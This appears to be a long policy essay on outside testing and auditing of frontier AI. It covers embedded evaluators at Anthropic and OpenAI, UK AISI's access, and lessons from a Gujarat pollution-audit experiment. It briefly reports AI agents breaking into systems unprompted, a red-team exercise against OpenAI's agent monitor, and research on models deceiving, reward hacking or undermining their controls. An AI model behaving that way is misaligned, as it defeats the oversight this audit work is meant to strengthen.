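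On December 6, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a law requiring independent tests. He told the BBC that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it legislated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). A day earlier, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called for independent researchers to see advanced models before their commercial release, as happens with aircraft and medicines. The government prefers to seek common international safeguards while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, though Prime Minister Andy Burnham has kept open the option of acting sooner.

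Reynolds's position doesn't necessarily contradict the October clause, because a minister could want a reserve power over suppliers to power stations and hospitals without wanting every frontier model to pass a test before anyone in Britain can use it. Still, as of early December, UK AISI has no general right to test a model if its developer refuses.

### Would compulsion have worked?

One argument for compulsory access is that developers with weak safeguards have more reason to refuse testers than developers with strong ones, who lose little by inviting them in. Under a voluntary system, testers may therefore see least of the products that most need testing. A legal right to access would also free testers from worrying that a developer might respond to a harsh report by withholding its next model.

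September's events are a weaker argument for a British law than they first appear. If Britain had required UK AISI to test every frontier model before its sale in the country, Anthropic and OpenAI would have faced a British duty to share Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol and a White House request not to. They could most easily have satisfied both governments by launching everywhere except Britain, which would have denied British customers the models without letting UK AISI test them. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, so a condition on British sales would not have applied to it. The October clause is written to apply more widely, but sanctioning an American company for obeying its own government would soon lead to a diplomatic dispute.

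Reynolds's worry about lost access is harder to quantify. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. If a testing law brought Britain up to the European figure, about four more releases in every hundred would come late or not at all. That seems tolerable in exchange for serious tests, although the estimate assumes that a testing law would have about the same effect as all of Europe's regulation. The harm would also be uneven, because delaying the one model that can find flaws in hospital software matters more than delaying ten chatbots.

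A better argument for the voluntary system is that it encourages companies to be candid. Anthropic volunteered known weaknesses in 2025, and a law requiring companies to do that would be much harder to write than one requiring them to hand over a model. If handing over models became compulsory, UK AISI could receive more of them but get less help from companies in understanding them.

Money limits both approaches. Metreweli compared the institute's £80 million a year with more than £2 trillion of annual spending on AI worldwide, or about £25,000 for every pound the institute has. If the institute had to test every frontier model, the work would fall to the same staff who spent August and September rebuilding their test environment.

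Cavanaugh and Camilleri would prefer the institute to depend less on early access. They suggest that it help build a British AI testing industry, in which firms would all use the institute's free evaluation software, Inspect, and the national accreditation service would certify them. The institute could also research how countries might verify each other's claims about AI. These projects would give it work that no foreign government could interrupt. They would not replace tests like the institute's work on GPT-5, because a certified private firm would also need OpenAI to give it access.

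A narrower law might keep most of the benefit. It could require developers that sell in Britain to give the institute the complete product, including its safeguards, by the day of release, and let the institute publish how long it took to break those safeguards. Developers would not have to hand over an unguarded model, so the US government would have less reason to object and the institute would have less to keep secure. Testers could not stop a bad release under such a law, but they could report on it without the company's permission. The United States could go further, since most of the leading developers are there and no foreign government would be in the way, but Executive Order 14409 leaves participation voluntary.

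## Outside assessors placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Government testers usually get a model when it is nearly ready for release. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let other outside assessors work inside their companies, where they can also see how staff train, test and monitor unannounced models.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives reasons for placing outside assessors inside AI companies. Tests on a finished model could not have caught problems like the breach of Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model, such as whether its monitors cover every place the model runs. Attacks on Anthropic's classifiers could not have revealed that the classifiers were not running on its contractor platforms.

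In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) said both companies then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the assessors at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

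Fears about outside assessors' security have some basis. METR's *Updates* lists two security incidents at METR, which had already reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. Attackers stole one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### The terms

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members use company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how models behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the analysis of what goes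 on inside a model.

OpenAI's terms differ from one assessor to another. Several entries in the right-hand column apply to Transluce, which described its conditions in unusual detail.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the assessor | Anthropic | OpenAI, which must also approve each embedded member of Transluce's staff |
| Who pays | METR's donors; Anthropic provides laptops and office space | METR and Transluce take no money from OpenAI, which covers Transluce's computing costs |
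| What assessors may see | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams do | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Who sets the scope | METR assesses risks, incidents and practices, but Anthropic can decline individual requests | OpenAI and each assessor agree on a subject; OpenAI rules on Transluce's requests for more access |
| Redaction and delay | Anthropic has no veto but may remove information in predefined categories | OpenAI may redact confidential information and request delays; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
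| Disputes | METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee |
| Conflicts and later employment | Evaluators should hold no equity in the company | Assessors disclose conflicts and accept cooling-off periods; OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for conflicts |

The largest difference is scope. At Anthropic, METR can investigate problems that nobody foresaw when the contract was written, while each of OpenAI's assessors has a specific question to answer. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the programme fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged on September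 12. OpenAI responded in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Transluce will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but its public report can cover only released models. This rule could keep important findings from the public. If an internal model turned out to be the most deceptive of the group, for example, readers would not learn that from Transluce.

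Transluce will send its full findings, without redactions, to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which also hears Transluce's complaints about access and redactions. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of OpenAI, only two of that board's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board. That count covers the whole board rather than the committee, but it is a reason to doubt that the committee is fully independent of the company.

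Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This term deserves copying because it lets readers at least see where the assessment has gaps, without OpenAI giving away any secrets.

### Money and other kinds of dependence

Donors fund METR, which has never accepted money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. In the six months to August it raised commitments of about $71 million, so no developer could starve it of cash. It does use large amounts of free computing from the companies it studies. (It also lists UK AISI among its supporters, which matters more for its review of the institute's July incident than for its work at Anthropic.)

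An assessor that takes no fee from a company can still have a reason to stay on good terms with it. METR needs access from companies, which donors cannot provide. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this had affected how it designed the exercise. For example, it offered participants a "silent exit option".

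Goodfire's position is more awkward because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Goodfire also plans to publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire does not badly need OpenAI's approval, but its owners might hope for a better offer.

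People also move between assessors and developers. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI, and Jasmine Wang led a team at UK AISI before she returned to OpenAI. An assessor who hopes to work at OpenAI has a reason to judge it gently. Cooling-off periods, which usually keep people out of certain jobs for a while, can weaken that incentive if they are long enough.

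### Little on misuse so far

None of the four assessments at OpenAI covers whether the safeguards around a released model stop people from misusing it. OpenAI says the first ones focus on alignment and on safeguards for models "during training and internal use".

Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will check whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone reading the model's reasoning would notice it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and has provisionally agreed to also test the company's monitors. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's alignment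 tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training.

At Anthropic, METR's work has also been about what models might do of their own accord and how fast AI is speeding up research. Anthropic is working with two other evaluators, the consultancy Accenture and SecureBio, which tested GPT-6 Astra's refusals. SecureBio is well placed to judge protection against biological misuse and is the most likely of all these assessors to examine it, but Anthropic gives SecureBio and Accenture less access and more limited rights to publish than it gives METR.

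The emphasis on alignment is understandable after a summer in which AI agents broke into other people's systems without being told to, but it leaves the verdicts on misuse safeguards largely unchanged. An embedded assessor assigned to those safeguards could check that the classifiers run on every platform, count the jailbreaks still unfixed at release, and read what OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended.

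### What METR has published

METR has produced more than any other outside assessor so far. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with researchers from August 12 to October 29. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

METR published the result on November 5. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the old one. In the main analysis, a combined benchmark score rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, but other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by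 October. Faster improvement matters for safeguards because it makes existing ones inadequate sooner.

Anthropic's public Risk Report in August said that AI was speeding up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was not false, but few people without access to the private version would have guessed how close the estimate was to two.

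Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators say they could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Sam McCandlish, whom Brinsa identifies as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them, saying the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

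Anthropic's redaction rights were also broader than the October announcement suggested. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, lists customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures as examples of the narrow categories Anthropic described. For the November assessment, however, METR says Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR had begun that work two months before the announcement, so the parties may have been following older terms. If so, METR's next report should disclose more.

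METR has also reviewed parts of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under an older agreement that gave Anthropic a veto, which it did not use. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

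At OpenAI, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the company's system for detecting misbehaviour by its own agents. They reported several new vulnerabilities on October 22, before OpenAI announced its four agreements. Transluce planned to start only in early December, so most results from those agreements will come in 2027.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, has warned against expecting too much from such audits. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. If she is right, heavy redaction does more damage here than it would in an established field, because other researchers need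 to examine the reasoning before anyone can agree on a method.

### Whether staff will talk

Assessors can ask for a document only if they know it exists. Employees know whether their team quietly dropped a test, ignores an alarm, or guessed a figure in the safety report. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

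At Anthropic, METR learned things from conversations with researchers that benchmark scores alone would not have revealed. One researcher said people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI help they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up, which suggests that AI should not get all the credit. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on similar risks.

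OpenAI's rules are tighter. Von Arx said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo may talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says the assessors can ask to speak to more people.

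Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule is sensible because an employee can be mistaken and a published rumour would be hard to retract. But to get confirmation, Apollo has to take the claim to OpenAI, which may then be able to work out who made it.

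That would worry employees more after October, when OpenAI dismissed Wang, Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who all worked on safety and alignment. A week later the three wrote to the company's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argue that the dismissals and the publicity around them had made former colleagues afraid to work openly with outside groups. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, so his dismissal left outside investigators without the person they dealt with.

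The three respond to accusations about how they handled information, not about their views on safety. They deny leaking material to The Information about models that would be harder to monitor, and say its article harmed their own work. Korbak and Balesni say their contacts with outsiders were part of their jobs, and that Korbak followed the existing rules while OpenAI was still writing new ones. Wang says she had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting and asked OpenAI to remove her access when she no longer needed it. She also says she accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. All three say nobody at OpenAI ever raised with them a rumour about a shared board-level memo.

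OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* urges staff to speak up about safety and has a section against retaliation. The policy does not settle the dispute over the dismissals, because a company can protect people who raise concerns and still dismiss someone for mishandling confidential information. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who is not neutral because he helps AI whistleblowers, treats the dismissals as a warning about self-regulation.

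But whoever is right, other employees are less likely to talk to assessors if they are unsure which conversations could get them fired. Suppose ten people know about a gap in a company's safeguards, and each has a 20% chance of mentioning it to an assessor. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 5%, that falls to about 40%. If, in addition, only two of the ten are on the approved list, it falls to about 10%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that each person decides independently, whereas a public dismissal frightens everyone at once.

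Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. That would help even if every dismissal was justified. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or give auditors much less access. OpenAI signed up METR in November, but with narrower access than Altman had promised. This does not show that the dismissals caused the narrower access, since Anthropic had also been bargaining over control.

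### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. Their daily work is similar, since both have desks in the building, see confidential records, talk to staff and can watch how things change over months, which someone visiting for a three-day test cannot do.

METR has much less authority than a bank examiner. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks, and the law entitles its examiners to look into all of a bank's affairs. The agency can order a bank to stop a dangerous practice, fine it or remove its managers. METR is at Anthropic by invitation. If it found a serious weakness in a safeguard, it could tell the company and, subject to redactions, the public, but it could not order a repair or delay a release.

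Legal powers help only if supervisors use them. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had noticed weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Bank examiners also have an easier job in one respect, because regulators have agreed on ways to measure a bank's capital and bad loans, but nobody has an equivalent measure of the chance that a model will deceive its developer.

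METR compares well with bank examiners on disclosure. Examiners normally keep their findings confidential, and the public mostly learns of them when the regulator takes formal action. METR can publish its conclusions and object to what Anthropic removed. It needs that right more than an examiner does because publicity is almost the only pressure it can apply.

Bank examiners work for a public agency, although banks pay for much of this supervision. The Comptroller's office gets most of its money from compulsory fees, which it sets itself. A bank that dislikes its examiner's report cannot withhold the fee or hire a more lenient examiner. American law also bars senior examiners, for a year after they leave the agency, from taking a job at a bank they recently supervised. METR refuses company money, so Anthropic and OpenAI cannot pressure it by withholding payment, but they still choose who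 comes in and whether to invite them back.

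## An experiment on auditors chosen and paid by those they inspect

A two-year experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provides some of the best evidence on how honestly inspectors report when the party they inspect chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the experiment with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

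### How factories bought their audits

From 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired a certified private firm, which was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports and close plants that exceeded pollution limits, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

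Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At those prices, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported. Plants could shop around for a favourable report, so auditors known to be lenient won more work.

### Random assignment, fixed fees and repeat measurements

The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers picked 233 at random for a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

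- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

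Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

### Fewer false passes

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. The limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded it, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did.

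Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The table shows how reliable a reported pass was, calculated from the paper's results.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
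| Share of violations that auditors passed | about 65% | about 14% |
| Share of passes that were correct | about 66% | about 92% |

The last two rows assume that auditors never failed a reading that was really within the limit. Gujarat's certified auditors did almost as badly as the invented Judge A, who approved 70% of insufficient safeguards. Under the reform, they did slightly better than Judge B.

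Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The estimate depends partly on a few extreme readings in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

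The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This is probably because plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was only slightly over.

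### Which change did the work?

The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from independence alone, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. The sample was too small to test each part separately. The headline figure of 80% comes from the last season of the second year, when all four parts were in force.

Duflo and colleagues expected the parts of the reform to depend on each other. An auditor assigned at random could still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings. With checks alone, auditors would still compete for clients who wanted leniency. Random assignment would also achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of the work.

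The accuracy bonus seems to have had its own effect. Reported pollution in the reformed group fell gradually during the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main one because the researchers did not assign the bonus at random. Auditors in the reformed group were already reporting more pollution than the control group before the bonus began, so the other three parts of the reform together also had an effect.

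The researchers could rule out that the reform simply attracted more honest audit firms, because some firms worked in both groups at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the reformed terms. Since their honesty depended on the terms of the job, a developer does not remove the conflict of interest by hiring a reputable tester.

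Gujarat made random assignment part of its audit rules in 2015. J-PAL reports that software now matches auditors to plants, so neither auditors nor officials can choose the pairings.

### From chimneys to safeguards

A company that red-teams for an AI developer and hopes to be hired again has much the same incentive as Gujarat's auditors. The bias may be smaller, since AI testers often publish under their own names and many chose the work because they worry about the risks. Duflo and colleagues think concern for their reputation can keep auditors honest more effectively in a market with only a few firms, but add that recent American financial history shows reputation is not enough.

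Repeat measurements would be harder to copy for AI safeguards. Two competent teams with the same instrument should get similar readings from one chimney, and the law sets a limit for those readings. Safeguards have no such legal limit, and a team that finds no jailbreak may have met strong safeguards or may have searched badly. Nobody can pay testers for accurate verdicts on sufficiency when nobody knows the right answer. A second team could still repeat a random fifth of the first team's work, such as its checks on whether old jailbreaks have stopped working. A developer or a central fund can also pay for each jailbreak that someone else can reproduce, as bug bounties do. That rewards testers for finding faults, but not for correctly concluding that there are no serious ones.

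Unannounced checks matter because companies can prepare for inspections they know about. Gujarat's auditors booked their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters harder on the day of the visit. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the AI version of this problem as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines cut their emissions during official tests. A developer could give testers a better-protected version of a model than the public gets. Tests through ordinary customer accounts, like FAR.AI's, guard against this.

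Random assignment requires a large enough pool of testers. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms were at work, whereas Brundage and colleagues estimated at the end of 2025 that organisations dedicated to testing frontier AI for safety had only a few hundred full-time specialists in total. Random assignment among so few could send experts on deception to judge a biology classifier. Testers also need time to learn a system, so assignments would have to be long, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for financial audits. A central fund would end AI testers' dependence on developers for money but not for access, which someone other than the developer would have to be able to grant.

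Gujarat's regulator could also cut off a factory's electricity. Most people who test AI safeguards aren't backed by a regulator with similar power, so even an honest report might change less than one did in Gujarat.

### Is it enough to query the model?

Even an honest auditor needs enough access to judge a system. In early 2024, outside audits of leading models mostly relied on "black-box" access, in which the auditor can only send queries and read the answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this was too little. Nobody can try every possible input, so such an auditor can show that a failure exists but can hardly rule one out. The auditor also cannot study the filters separately from the model.

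"White-box" access lets an auditor examine the model's internal workings. The auditor can then calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a prompt push the model towards a harmful answer. The auditor can also train the model further to find out whether it still has dangerous knowledge that it refuses to share. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have the developer's documentation and internal test results, partly so they could concentrate on what the developer had not tested.

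*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access is the necessary minimum because it carries less risk than deeper access, anyone can easily repeat the tests, and the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. This is a good argument for misuse, because most misusers have only query access, and an attack that requires the model's internals may never threaten the product. But Casper and colleagues point out that people developed attacks on open models, whose internals they could see, and then used them successfully against GPT-4 and Claude 2.

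The two positions are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest when the question is whether safeguards are sufficient. Queries can be enough to reject safeguards, as FAR.AI's results for Gemini and Grok suggest. To accept them, a judge needs to know which layer stopped each attack and what would happen if that layer failed. Casper and colleagues would also require auditors to disclose their access and methods, so that readers could tell how thoroughly the auditors had searched when they reported finding no problems.

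### Four levels of assurance

Two years later, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for describing how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What a verdict on safeguards would rest on | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests of one system with its filters on and off, and the company's word for much of the rest | Gaps between documents and practice |
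| 2: Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Repeats of some company tests, the unredacted safety case, staff interviews, and a check that the tested model is the one in use | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample |
| 3: High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, records and staff, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4: Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Separate audit teams, surprise inspections and tamper-evident records | Entirely new methods of evasion |

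They recommended Level 1 for all frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought Level 3 very difficult and Level 4 infeasible at the time.

The scale helps explain how auditors could have missed the contractor platforms where Anthropic's classifiers were not running. A Level 1 audit of the public product would not have covered them, and a Level 2 audit would have found them only if the auditor had happened to sample them. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, where the auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company. They want audits to cover whole organisations for this reason.

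But the levels describe only how sure the auditor is. Judging whether safeguards are sufficient also requires a standard, which even a Level 4 audit would not supply. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there are no agreed detailed criteria. They suggest that auditors define success in writing before they see any results, and they mention proposals for governments to set a tolerable level of risk and let private bodies decide how to stay below it. That level of risk would be the threshold, T, in the formula of Clymer and colleagues.

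Other parts of the plan address the auditor's incentives. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. A supervisory body, modelled on the one the United States created for accountants after Enron, could have a second auditor redo an audit, much like Gujarat's repeat measurements. At Level 3, someone other than the company would have to pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues do not choose a payment system, but they list a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy and payment by insurers. They like insurers because insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk. This incentive is weaker for catastrophes, since an insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion has little reason to care whether the damage is $10 billion or $100 billion.

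Brundage has a stake in such audits because he runs AVERI, an institute that promotes them. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, its funders include employees of leading AI companies, from whom METR refuses money, and the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed an insurance standard that takes audits into account.

Some less ambitious rules already exist. METR, Transluce, SecureBio and others founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its AEF-1 standard rules out payment that depends on the result and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. It also covers disclosure of who did the testing and what limits they faced. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra did not give this information for its four private red-teaming organisations. The European Union's code of practice requires independent outside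 evaluations, but makes an exception when a company cannot find qualified assessors. Few specialists are available, so that exception could apply often.

### Cost, secrecy and speed

A million dollars is a small sum for a company that trains frontier models, but even a Level 1 audit could deter a start-up from launching a product. The shortage of auditors probably limits auditing more than money does. Brundage and colleagues warn that if governments demand more audits than the field can supply, auditors will cut corners. In Gujarat, the law required audits from every eligible plant, and many plants bought reports for less than the cost of taking the measurements.

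Developers also fear that deeper access will leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues proposed letting auditors run tests remotely without being able to copy the model, or work in secure rooms at the company, under contracts with penalties for leaks. Engineers have since worked with Anthropic and UK AISI to test secure hardware that protects the company's model from the auditor and the auditor's tests from the company, though only on small systems not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board and sometimes regulators, and giving the public a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. This would stop a company from quoting only the flattering parts, but outsiders still could not check the auditor's reasoning.

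The hardest objection to answer is that audits are too slow. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model, and a Level 2 audit takes months. If every audit started from scratch, either the release would have to wait or millions of people would be using the model before the verdict arrived. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine slow-changing matters, such as a company's procedures, once or twice a year, review each major release, and leave daily changes to automated monitoring. An auditor who already knew the company could judge a new model much faster.

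Each certificate would list the model version and safeguard settings it covered, and would lapse if either changed materially. There is no agreed definition of a material change. Because classifiers change so often, a strict definition would leave most products uncertified most of the time, while a loose one would make the certificate nearly worthless.
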